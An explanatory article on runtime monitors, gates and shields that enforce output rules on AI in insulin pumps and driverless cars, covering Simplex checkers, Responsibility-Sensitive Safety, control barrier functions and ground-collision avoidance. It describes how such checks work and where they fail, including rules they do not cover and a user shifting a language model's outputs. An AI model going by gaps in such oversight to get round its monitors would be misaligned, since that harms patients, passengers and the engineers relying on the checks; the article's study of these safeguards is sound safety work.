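# Runtime enforcement and verification of output rules for AI in medicine and transport

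## What an output rule is and how a monitor enforces it

An output rule is a stated limit on the words, numbers or actions a system may output, such as "never deliver more than this much insulin" or "never drive past a school bus that is letting children off". Runtime enforcement applies such a rule while the system runs. A separate component, the monitor, checks each output before it takes effect and allows, blocks or changes it. Firewalls and operating systems have worked this way for decades. Engineers now want to apply the same kind of check to artificial intelligence in medicine and transport, where a bad output can injure someone within minutes.

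Two machines illustrate the idea. One is an insulin pump for a person with type 1 diabetes, in which an AI program reads a glucose sensor and proposes doses. The other is a driverless car that has stopped behind a school bus with flashing red lights. The car must stay stopped until the lights go off, a rule that Waymo's driverless taxis have broken in service. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), an order of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), already defines a device similar to the pump, which calculates drug doses from glucose and other readings and commands a separate pump to deliver them.

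### The insulin cap, worked through

Suppose the pump may deliver at most 6 units of insulin in any 4 hours. The cap and the doses below are invented, but similar limits exist. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) describes systems that limit the insulin active in the body at one time. According to Tandem's user guide for its Mobi pump, the largest single dose the pump will give automatically is 6 units.

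A specification is the rule written in a form a machine can check. Here, the specification is that at every time *t*, the doses delivered between *t* − 4 hours and *t* must add up to no more than 6. One morning, the AI proposes three doses.

| Time | Proposed dose | Already delivered in the window | Total if allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 3 units | 0 | 3 | allow |
| 9:30 | 2 units | 3 | 5 | allow |
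| 11:00 | 4 units | 5 | 9 | block, or trim to 1 |

A monitor watches a running system and reports whether a rule holds. A gate is a monitor that can also allow, block, replace or escalate an output before it takes effect. Vendors of AI products call a gate a "guardrail". No gate can control every event. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, an insulin pump's gate can prevent a dose, but it can only observe the rise in glucose after lunch.

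The fallback is what the system does in place of a blocked output. If the gate blocks the 11:00 dose outright, the wearer gets nothing and the total stays at 5. If it trims the dose to 1 unit, the total reaches the cap exactly, and room for another 3 units opens at noon, when the 8:00 dose drops out of the window. Both choices obey the rule, and nothing in the rule favors either. The gate could also sound an alarm and ask the wearer what to do. A fallback in which a person makes the decision is called a handoff.

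Commercial pumps already differ in their fallbacks, though these are usually triggered by missing data rather than a forbidden dose. ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes care and education specialists, compares them. Tandem's Control-IQ system returns to manual mode after 20 minutes without sensor data. After a long period of maximum delivery, another system stays in automated mode but prompts the wearer to check the sensor. The iLet pump has no manual mode. After 72 hours on glucose readings that the wearer enters, it stops delivering insulin until the sensor reconnects.

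### Soundness and transparency

A gate is sound if it lets through nothing that breaks the rule. Soundness is easy to achieve but of little use alone. A gate that blocked every dose would never let the pump exceed 6 units, but it would leave the wearer without insulin. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) notes that soundness does not limit how much a gate interferes. A gate must therefore also be transparent, meaning that it leaves every compliant output unchanged. The cap gate is both sound and transparent, since it lets the 3 and the 2 through unchanged and stops the 4.

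Computer scientists often define transparency for whole runs of a system rather than for single outputs. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, require a gate to preserve any execution that already obeys the rule. A gate that refuses all insulin for a week after one excessive proposal would meet this definition, because it never disturbs a run that complies from start to finish, but it would block dozens of harmless doses. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement* notes this weakness and adds a stricter condition, "eventual transparency". For a pump or a car, the output-by-output definition is the useful one.

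A transparent monitor, one that leaves permitted outputs unchanged, can still change every output it receives. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, tested an AI dosing system on simulated patients. A learned model predicts glucose, and a planner searches for a good dose every five minutes. A fixed "Safety Layer" then replaces the planner's dose with the nearest one inside two bounds, a maximum dose and a maximum change from the previous dose. If *A* is the set of permitted doses and *a*<sub>plan</sub> is the planner's dose, the pump delivers the *a* in *A* that minimises (*a* − *a*<sub>plan</sub>)². The layer is transparent because a planned dose already in *A* is delivered unchanged. In the run the researchers analysed, however, it changed every proposed dose, by 1.665 units on average.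 They suggest that the bounds were too tight, the planner was too aggressive, or both. They also warn that a dose within the bounds does not guarantee safe glucose afterwards.

### Counting a gate's errors

Arithmetic on a correct record makes no mistakes, but many gates can't rely on such a check. A filter is a gate whose verdict comes from a trained model instead of a fixed rule, and it will make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of violating outputs that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant outputs that it stops. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of gates for AI agents, expresses these rates as the conditional probabilities of a "compliant" verdict given a violation and a "violation" verdict given compliance.

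Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter judges 1,000 proposed doses, of which 40 break the cap and 960 obey it. It lets through 2 of the 40 and blocks 48 of the 960, so both error rates are 5%. But it has blocked 86 doses in all, 38 rightly and 48 wrongly, so 56% of its blocks are mistakes. The same filter could therefore be reported as having "56% false alarms" or a "5% false-block rate".

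Published false-alert figures are easy to confuse with false-block rates. Tandem's guide reports how well Control-IQ's low-glucose alert, a monitor that cannot block, predicted readings below 70 mg/dL fifteen minutes ahead. For one trial, it lists 57% false alerts and 41% missed alerts. The 57% appears to be a share of the alerts that sounded, so it cannot be compared directly with a false-block rate, which is a share of all compliant outputs.

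Counting errors requires knowing the right answers. An oracle is a procedure that provides them by deciding whether a complete output satisfies the rule. For the insulin cap, the oracle adds up the doses and compares the total with the cap.

### "Never" and "eventually"

If the pump goes past 6 units within four hours, it breaks the cap at that moment, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. The same is true of the school-bus rule when the car pulls out past the bus. Rules like these are called safety properties. Every violation happens at a definite moment, so a gate can stop it there. More precisely, if a run breaks the rule, then some finite beginning of that run already breaks it, no matter how the run continues.

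Theorists call a rule a liveness property if any finite sequence of events can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. Two examples are "after a high reading, the pump eventually gives a correction dose" and "once the lights go off, the car eventually drives on". However long the car has waited, it might still move in the next minute, so no observer can identify a moment of violation.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor whose only power is to stop the system can enforce only safety properties. His argument starts from the fact that such a monitor can base its decisions only on a single run, up to the present step.

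- It cannot compare the run with other runs that might have happened, so the rule must be one that each run keeps or breaks by itself.
- It cannot count on the future to mend a bad beginning, because the run might end right there. It has to reject that beginning at once.
- It has to reject every violating run after finitely many steps, or it never acts.

A rule that meets all of these conditions is a safety property. Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller may stop. Similarly, a stopping monitor on an insulin pump can keep insulin below a ceiling but cannot make the pump deliver it.

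The rule "correct a high reading within 30 minutes" is a safety property because there is a definite moment when it is violated. Schneider shows that a monitor that can only stop the machine still cannot enforce a rule of this form, because time keeps passing after the machine halts. If the deadline is counted in the machine's own steps instead of minutes, the monitor can enforce it, since a halted machine takes no more steps. Every rule a stopping monitor can enforce is therefore a safety property, but it cannot enforce every safety property. Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor able to insert and suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

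Schneider also described how to build such a monitor as a small state machine that runs alongside the system. The car's monitor needs only two states, "clear" and "hold". It switches from "clear" to "hold" when a bus ahead has active signals, and back to "clear" when the signals turn off. The driving software submits each step to the monitor before taking it. The "hold" state has a transition for staying still but none for moving forward, so the monitor blocks any step that would move the car.

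The rule's logic is simple, but "active signals on a bus ahead" is difficult because some part of the car has to compute it from camera images. Schneider recognized the general problem that a formal term has to cover every way the real event can occur, including those buried deep in the system. He also required that the monitor's inputs be correct and complete, and that the system be unable to tamper with the monitor. An insulin pump's gate fails the completeness requirement if the rule covers all the insulin a person takes and the wearer also injects some with a pen.

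### Where a gate can sit

A gate can be placed at several points between the sensor and the system's effect on the world. An input gate screens data before it reaches the AI. The FDA order requires something of this kind, since the dose controller must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. An input gate acts earliest, but it can only predict from the input whether the output will break the rule.

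The gate removes forbidden options while the AI is still generating its output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a gate can block any token that would lead to forbidden text. A driving planner can likewise restrict its search to plans in which the car stays stationary. Zhang and colleagues do this for insulin dosing by applying the Safety Layer inside the planner's simulations as well as at the end, so that the planner evaluates the doses the pump will actually deliver.

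A gate on the finished output checks it as a whole, whether it is an answer, a dose or a planned path. Ray mentions interceptors that examine an AI agent's request to use a tool and return an allow or block verdict before the tool runs. Waiting for the finished output causes delay, and a chatbot that shows its words as it writes them will have shown much of its answer before the gate can check it.

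The last position is the actuator, the part that acts on the world. Tandem's pump has a maximum dose of 25 units, and a limit in the pump itself applies whichever program requests the dose. A brake interlock could do the same for the car. An actuator gate is hard to bypass, but it receives only a number or a voltage, so a gate at the brake can't detect a school bus. Designers can put monitors at several positions, and Schneider showed that monitors that work by stopping the program enforce all their rules at once when run in series.

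### Why AI makes the task harder

A gate on an older device had few possible outputs to check. According to Tandem's guide, a user can request a dose between 0.05 and 25 units in steps of 0.01, so an engineer could list all of the roughly 2,500 possible doses. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10<sup>940</sup> different answers of 200 tokens each. A driving system's commands are simpler (steer, accelerate, brake), but whether a command is allowed depends on the scene around the car, and there are also too many possible scenes to list.

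Many of the rules also depend on the meaning of the output. Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and moves money. One of its rules caps the total transferred to any recipient in a day, much like the insulin cap, and a counter can enforce it. Another forbids sending personal information to anyone not on an approved list, but a counter can't tell whether a paragraph contains personal information. A medical chatbot rule such as "never advise a patient to stop a prescribed drug" raises the same problem, because the advice can be worded in any number of ways or only hinted at. The nearest thing to an oracle is a clinician's reading, and clinicians may disagree.

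In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, a paper on monitoring autonomous systems, Ferrando (2025) sorts checks by depth. Syntactic monitoring looks for forbidden words or patterns, semantic monitoring enforces constraints specific to the field, and predictive monitoring tries to catch a violation before it happens. He favours checks at run time because he thinks verifying language models before deployment is impractical, given that their reasoning is opaque, their answers vary between runs and their developers keep updating them. Learned driving software poses a related problem, since proofs before deployment usually assume a complete model of the system and its surroundings.

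The monitor's check must be correct before an output takes effect, often within a fraction of a second, because the output cannot be undone. Insulin injected under the skin reaches its peak effect about an hour after the dose, as Zhang and colleagues note, and it cannot be removed in the meantime. Similarly, a car cannot undo passing a bus.

Engineers who accept all of this still disagree about where the assurance should come from. Some rely on a checker small enough to prove correct, so that the system it checks doesn't have to be trusted. Others would build the generator so that it cannot produce a forbidden output. Developers of learned filters accept that some violations will get through, and report a measured miss rate instead of a proof. Advocates of verification want to establish the model's behaviour before deployment. Another group would keep a person behind the filter to decide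 the cases that no machine should settle. These groups disagree about whether the rule can be written down, whether blocking an output makes the patient or passenger safer, whether the checker and the system fail on the same cases, how much testing is enough, and what regulators will accept in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

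## The case for a small, proven checker around an untrusted system

Because complex software is opaque, some engineers use runtime assurance instead of trying to prove the software correct. They put a simple checker between the software and the machine, keep an equally simple backup controller ready to take over, and prove only those two parts. If both are correct, the machine keeps its safety rule whatever the complex software does.

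A small checker is appealing largely because it saves work. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper on driverless cars, judge that techniques for proving properties of neural networks need too much computing to handle the large networks in current driving systems. A rule for when to brake, however, is a few lines of arithmetic that an engineer can check by hand. The proof also remains valid when the AI is retrained, so a developer who replaces the driving model every month can keep the same checker, provided the brakes, tyres and sensors stay the same. The proof doesn't require an estimate of how often the AI goes wrong, which is hard to get when errors are rare.

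### How Simplex works

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois and a co-author of *Synergistic Simplex*, gave the idea its standard form, which he called Simplex and explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A Simplex system has an advanced controller that does the job well but nobody has proven. In a driverless car, this is the learned driving software. The system also has a backup controller that does much less. The car's backup might only brake to a stop in its lane, and an insulin pump's might only suspend delivery. The backup can be slow and uncomfortable, as long as engineers can prove what it does.

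The proof depends on the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup could take over and keep the rule from then on. Many states obey the rule but are not recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s ten metres from a wall has not yet hit it, but can no longer brake in time.

The insulin pump has a slower version of the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of active insulin will lower the wearer's glucose by 30 mg/dL, and that the rule is to stay above 70. At a reading of 140 with 2 units active, glucose will settle near 80 if the pump suspends delivery. With 3 units active, it will fall to about 50, and the pump cannot prevent this because it can only withhold insulin. The recoverable set therefore depends on both the glucose reading and the insulin already in the body.

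The last part is the switching rule. Before each proposed action takes effect, the checker computes which states the machine could be in at the next check. If all of those states are recoverable, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup acts instead.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows why the switch to the backup has to come early. Suppose the backup brakes at 4 m/s². It needs *v*²/8 metres to stop from a speed *v*, so at 20 m/s the car is recoverable if it is at least 50 m from the obstacle. The checker runs ten times a second. At 52 m, the advanced controller requests an acceleration of 3 m/s². The car is still recoverable, with 2 m to spare, but if the checker allowed the request, a tenth of a second later the car would be just under 50 m away and travelling at 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 51.5 m, so even with the backup braking as hard as it could, the car would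 hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. The checker must therefore refuse the acceleration at 52 m. For this request the cutoff is about 53.5 m, and a real design would add more for sensor error, computing time and the delay before the brakes take effect.

The car starts in a recoverable state. At each check, either the proposed action leads only to recoverable states, or the backup acts and keeps the car in one. The car therefore never leaves the recoverable set, and so never hits the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues spell out the assumptions behind this safety argument, none of which concerns the AI. The checker must never approve an unsafe action. The backup must always have a safe action available, and that action must lead to a state where this is still true. The system must also be operating under the conditions for which the engineers proved all this.

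A Simplex checker is sound but not fully transparent, at least if the rule is "hit nothing". In the example, the advanced controller might have accelerated for a tenth of a second and then steered around the obstacle. The checker still blocks the acceleration, because it allows an action only if the backup could recover afterward. A more capable backup enlarges the recoverable set and reduces these false blocks, but it is also harder to prove correct. Designers face a similar but smaller trade-off in deciding when to hand control back. If the advanced controller resumes as soon as the car is barely recoverable, control may switch back and forth several times a second, so designers usually require some extra margin.

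### Following distance: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The limit was easy to compute because the obstacle was stationary. In traffic, the obstacle is usually another car, whose driver may brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, addressed this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns "keep a safe distance" into a formula for the gap needed to avoid a collision in an assumed bad case.

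In the bad case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind doesn't react for a response time ρ, and during that time it is accelerating. Then it brakes, but only at a rate that its designers are sure it can manage. The minimum gap is the distance the rear car covers in all this, less the distance the front car covers while stopping:

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>f</sub>)

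Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration, *b*<sub>r</sub> is its guaranteed braking, and *b*<sub>f</sub> is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

In this example, both cars travel at 20 m/s. The following car has a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and a braking rate of 4 m/s². The lead car brakes at 8 m/s².

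| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at the starting speed during the response time | 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 m |
| Rear car's braking distance, from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² / 8 | 57.8 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 20² / 16 | −25 m |
| Minimum gap | | about 43 m |

At that speed, a 43 m gap is a little over two seconds of driving. When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS requires the rear car, after the response time, to brake at its guaranteed rate until the gap is safe again. In Simplex terms, gaps above the minimum are the recoverable set and the braking is the backup. RSS has similar rules for sideways gaps, right of way and road users hidden from view.

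Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to guarantee that a car following its rules won't cause a collision, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the car will never be in one. Another driver can cut in and leave a 10 m gap, and no rule for the rear car can prevent that. RSS requires the rear car to respond properly when this happens.

The result also depends heavily on the braking rates that engineers assume. If they assume that the lead car brakes no harder than the car behind it, at 4 m/s², the required gap drops from 43 m to 18 m. If a wet road cuts the following car's braking to 3 m/s² while the lead car can still manage 8, the required gap rises to 62 m, and a checker still using the old figure would approve gaps that are too short. The proof covers only the formula, so engineers still have to choose the braking rates and justify them.

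### Gradual limits: control barrier functions

RSS sets a threshold at which the car must start to brake. A control barrier function limits the system gradually as it nears danger, so the advanced controller can stay in charge for longer. Aaron Ames and other control theorists developed control barrier functions in their current form during the 2010s.

The engineer first defines a safety margin *h*, a number that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge. The checker then allows only actions for which

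d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive constant called the gain. In words, the margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it must shrink. At the edge, where *h* is zero, it may not shrink at all. A margin that starts at *h*<sub>0</sub> and obeys this condition is at least *h*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−γ*t*</sup> after a time *t*, which is always above zero. That is the whole safety proof, provided that the machine can always carry out some action that meets the condition.

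Let the margin be the distance to an obstacle, 10 m, and let the gain be 0.5 per second. The margin shrinks at the speed of approach, so the condition caps that speed at 0.5 × 10 = 5 m/s. If the AI requests 8 m/s, the checker picks the allowed speed *u* that minimises (*u* − 8)², which is 5 m/s. A request for 4 m/s passes unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' Safety Layer applies the same least-change correction to insulin doses, but here the bounds change with the state of the system, so when 4 m remain, the cap is 2 m/s.

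The example is slightly unrealistic, because a car can't slow from 8 m/s to 5 m/s instantly. A better margin subtracts the stopping distance from the gap. A car doing 8 m/s with brakes that can manage 4 m/s² needs 8 m to stop, so at 10 m its real margin is 2 m. Applying the condition to this margin requires the car to brake at 3.5 m/s² or more, which it can do. Most of the skill in using barrier functions lies in finding a margin that always leaves the machine a permitted action it can physically carry out. This takes a line of algebra for a car and a wall, but it is much harder for glucose, because insulin acts after a delay and people respond to it differently.

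A higher gain gives the AI more freedom but a smaller safety buffer. With a gain of 1 per second instead of 0.5, the AI in the first example could have approached at the full 8 m/s, and the correction would have been later and sharper. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, say that barrier functions intervene minimally but warn that the guarantees degrade when assumptions about the environment fail while the system is running. For example, a wet road weakens the guarantees of both barrier functions and RSS.

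### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The clearest field evidence for a checker with a simple backup comes from fighter aircraft, where the untrusted controller is a human pilot. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out under high g-forces, lost track of which way is up, or focused on something else. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its page *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

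Auto GCAS is very close to Simplex. It predicts a collision from navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a stored map of the terrain. The backup is a single manoeuvre. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the system switches to it when the predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile, and the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The pilot then gets control back, and can override the system at any time. Air Combat Command lists among the requirements that the system must prevent ground collisions, which is close to soundness, and that it must activate only when it has to, which is close to transparency.

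In the latest count, from December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The figures appear in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report on Israel's decision to fit the system to its F-16s. Lockheed Martin's own page gives the same numbers.

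The US Air Force has published other figures. Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Cremedas (2022), in *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES*, quotes the Air Force Safety Center's head of aviation safety as saying the system had saved 15 people. The difference of three seems to come from counting three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Safety Center credits the software in all three, but Lockheed Martin considers only the 2020 Alaska incident definite.

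These disagreements are small, and some of the cases are hard to dismiss. In one, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 headed for the ground. Auto GCAS began the recovery, and he regained consciousness in time to help pull up. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes in the F-16, but this is an estimate by one of the system's developers. A count of saves also leaves out false blocks, which matter because a pilot who dislikes the interruptions can override them.

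Pilots objected at first. Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Safety Center, told Cremedas that they used to complain about a computer flying their aircraft but now ask when they will get the system. The late trigger probably helped. Because a fighter can pull 5 g, the computer can leave the pilot in control until moments before the last chance to recover. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is also to begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers. *U.S. Navy Installing Automatic Ground Control Avoidance System for F/A-18s, EA-18s* (2025), a notice from the American aerospace engineers' institute AIAA, reports that the Navy published its request for the software in November 2025.

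Still, the ground is an unusually easy hazard to guard against. It doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A car has to detect moving obstacles with its own sensors, and an emergency stop can get it hit from behind.

### What driverless-car developers say they do

Several companies say the cars they develop have a layer that checks or overrules the learned software, but their accounts don't include the evidence an outsider would need to judge the layer.

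Nvidia's design comes closest to Simplex. At the CES trade show in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described two complete driving programs in the car Nvidia developed with Mercedes-Benz. One is Alpamayo, a learned model, and the other is a conventional program whose decisions engineers can trace. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when it has enough confidence in the situation and otherwise gives control to the conventional program. Huang's version differs from Sha's in two ways that matter for the proof. First, the backup is a whole driving system that took years to write, so it is far from small. Second, the evaluator tests confidence rather than whether the car can still recover, and a learned system can be confident and wrong.

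In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes its driver as a learned model that also produces explicit objects and road features, which software in the car can use to validate the model's planned path. Mobileye says it keeps its driving policy within the limits of RSS. The RSS rules are public, unlike the other two companies' checks, so an outsider can at least work out what a car that obeyed them would do.

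### Over-caution, and what Synergistic Simplex does about it

Critics of simple checkers object that they stop the machine far too often. The checker can't distinguish a bad case from an ordinary one, so it has to treat both as bad. A car that keeps 43 m from the vehicle ahead leaves room for others to cut in, and each one that does shortens the gap and forces the car to brake. The backup is also crude, so each false block is more disruptive than it would be with a gentler response.

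Bansal and colleagues measured the problem in Perception Simplex, an earlier design from their own group. It guards only against a learned obstacle detector failing to report an obstacle. A second detector applies ordinary geometry, instead of a learned model, to readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Its designers proved that it will find any obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Detection is therefore guaranteed at greater distances for taller obstacles.

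This sets a speed limit. Suppose that *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 m (invented values). The detector is then guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.7 m high at 50 m, and a car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in that distance from 20 m/s. For an obstacle 0.4 m high, detection is guaranteed only at 20 m, so the safe speed falls to about 12.6 m/s, before any allowance for delay.

If the geometric detector finds a dangerous obstacle that the AI has missed, the car brakes to a full stop. But the detector has no information about lanes, so the car also stops for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

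*Synergistic Simplex* lets information flow both ways between the checker and the learned software. In one direction, the checker responds to a bad plan by sending the learned planner the constraint that the plan violated, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and asking for a new plan. If the new plan passes the same check, the car follows it, and if it fails, the backup brakes. Safety here is easy to prove because the car executes only the backup's action or a plan that has passed the check.

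The other direction is more contentious. The researchers let the checker use some of the learned software's output, although they read certification standards as prohibiting this. They allow it only when the output comes from a function that is independent of the one being checked, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Lane detection qualifies because neither it nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. A learned step that prepares data for the obstacle detector doesn't qualify, because a single fault there could both stop the AI from detecting obstacles and mislead the checker. The researchers also exclude functions that come after the obstacle detector, such as the planner, because the resulting loop would fall outside their analysis.

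When the checker has lane positions, it brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther to the side.

The guarantee that survives is narrower than it may sound. If the lane detector is right and the obstacle detector fails, the car remains safe, exactly as in Perception Simplex. If both fail, neither design promises anything, but the newer one carries more risk, as the researchers' own formulas show. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a lane error makes the car's plan unsafe, *f*<sub>2</sub> the same chance for a missed obstacle, and *f*<sub>3</sub> the chance that a lane error misleads the checker. When both detectors have failed, the chance of an unsafe plan is

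- *f*<sub>1</sub> with Perception Simplex
- *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> with *Synergistic Simplex*
- *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> with no checker.

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 0.20, 0.56 and 0.92. In that case, the new link removes half of the protection. The researchers reply that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic, and they compare their reliance on lanes to the older design's reliance on working brakes. The comparison is fair but limited, because brakes are not a learned component. The proof also doesn't establish how often both detectors fail together, which matters a great deal and has to be tested.

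The researchers measured the gain by running a learned driving model in CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded the model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so that the car behaved as if it had failed to detect the obstacle. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

| Design | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed | Average time when completed |
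|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No car hit the obstacle near the lane, so the nine stops by Perception Simplex and the three by *Synergistic Simplex* were unnecessary. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both checkers prevented every collision. Neither car reached its destination, because the researchers ended a run once the car stopped.

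They tested the request for a new plan separately, in another simulator, nuPlan, because the model in CARLA can't accept outside constraints. There the car completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its own lane. It succeeded when the planner changed lanes early enough to avoid the checker's braking zone.

The jump from one completed route to seven is a large gain for one extra piece of information, but it comes from ten runs of one scenario with clear weather, no traffic, stationary obstacles and working sensors. The researchers also assumed correct lane detection throughout, so the tests did not cover wrong lane detection, the case in which the new link adds risk. They argue that the proof extends to obstacles moving away from the car, which covers much of motorway driving, but crossing pedestrians and oncoming cars remain unsolved.

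### A checker guards only its own rule

Making a checker less cautious does not protect against dangers its rule doesn't cover. A collision checker, for example, would let a car pass a stopped school bus when no child is in the road, because the car would hit nothing.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that were safe to drive but wrong for the trip, such as skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or using up the fuel allowance. Over 108 runs, a Simplex checker for driving safety detected none of these faults. The car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no checker.

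The researchers then tried a broader monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would make the driving unsafe or the mission impossible. Completed missions rose to 73%, and the share of runs that entered a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%. The monitor took only 0.08 milliseconds per step, so computing time was no obstacle. But it needed the checkpoints, restricted areas and fuel allowance in machine-readable form, and more than a quarter of the missions still failed.

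Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single checker can cover everything, because the facts it needs become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver sends a care robot run by a language model to check on patients in three rooms and bring them water. Before the robot moves, software can reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours. But it can learn that one room is closed for a clinical procedure only by checking the building's current state, and it can enforce a safe speed in a dim corridor only while the robot is driving there. The researchers propose a separate layer for each of these checks, each with a stated probability of working. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work together at least 97% of the time. Making the driving layer perfect would raise that minimum only to 98%.

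## The case for making forbidden outputs impossible to generate

A Simplex checker lets the AI propose any output and then blocks the unsafe ones. Some engineers would rather remove the forbidden options before the AI chooses, so that every output it can produce obeys the rule. If an insulin program can only choose doses from 0 to 1 unit, it can't order 4 units, and no later component has to catch that error.

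A system that deletes forbidden options rarely needs a crude emergency action, because the AI's best permitted choice replaces the forbidden one. Forbidden outputs also stay impossible whatever the model learned in training and whatever anyone types into it. A persuasive user can change the probabilities that a language model gives to its options, but can't bring back an option that the software has deleted. The method does require engineers to be able to work out, at every step, which choices can still lead to a permitted result.

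### Shields for learned controllers

In a machine that moves, the component that makes forbidden outputs impossible is called a shield. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) showed how to compute a shield automatically from a written rule. Their shield sits after the controller and changes its outputs as little as possible. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. In one design, the shield gives the controller a list of safe actions at each step, both during and after training, so the controller can learn without breaking the rule.

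To see how the computation works, suppose a car is approaching a stop line behind a school bus. The road is divided into cells, and the car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the car slows down by one, holds its speed or speeds up by one, then moves at the resulting speed. The rule is never to cross the line. With distances from 0 to 20 cells, there are 84 combinations of distance and speed, or states.

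The program starts with all 84 states. It deletes any state where every available action leads over the line or to a deleted state, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete.

| Round | States deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cells away at speed 2 or 3; 1 cell away at speed 3 | Even slowing down carries the car over the line |
| 2 | 2 cells away at speed 3 | Slowing down leads to 0 cells away at speed 2, which round 1 deleted |
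| 3 | None | The computation ends |

The car can obey the rule forever from each of the 80 remaining states. The shield removes any action that would take the car out of this set. When the car is 5 cells from the line at speed 2, speeding up would put it 2 cells away at speed 3, which is outside the set, so the shield removes that action. The learned controller can still choose between slowing down and holding speed.

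When others share the road, the program treats the problem as a game against them. It keeps a state only if the car has at least one action that leads to a surviving state whatever the other road users do.

The surviving states resemble the recoverable set in Simplex, but the computation covers every strategy the machine could follow, not just one fixed backup. A shield can therefore block fewer harmless actions than Simplex does.

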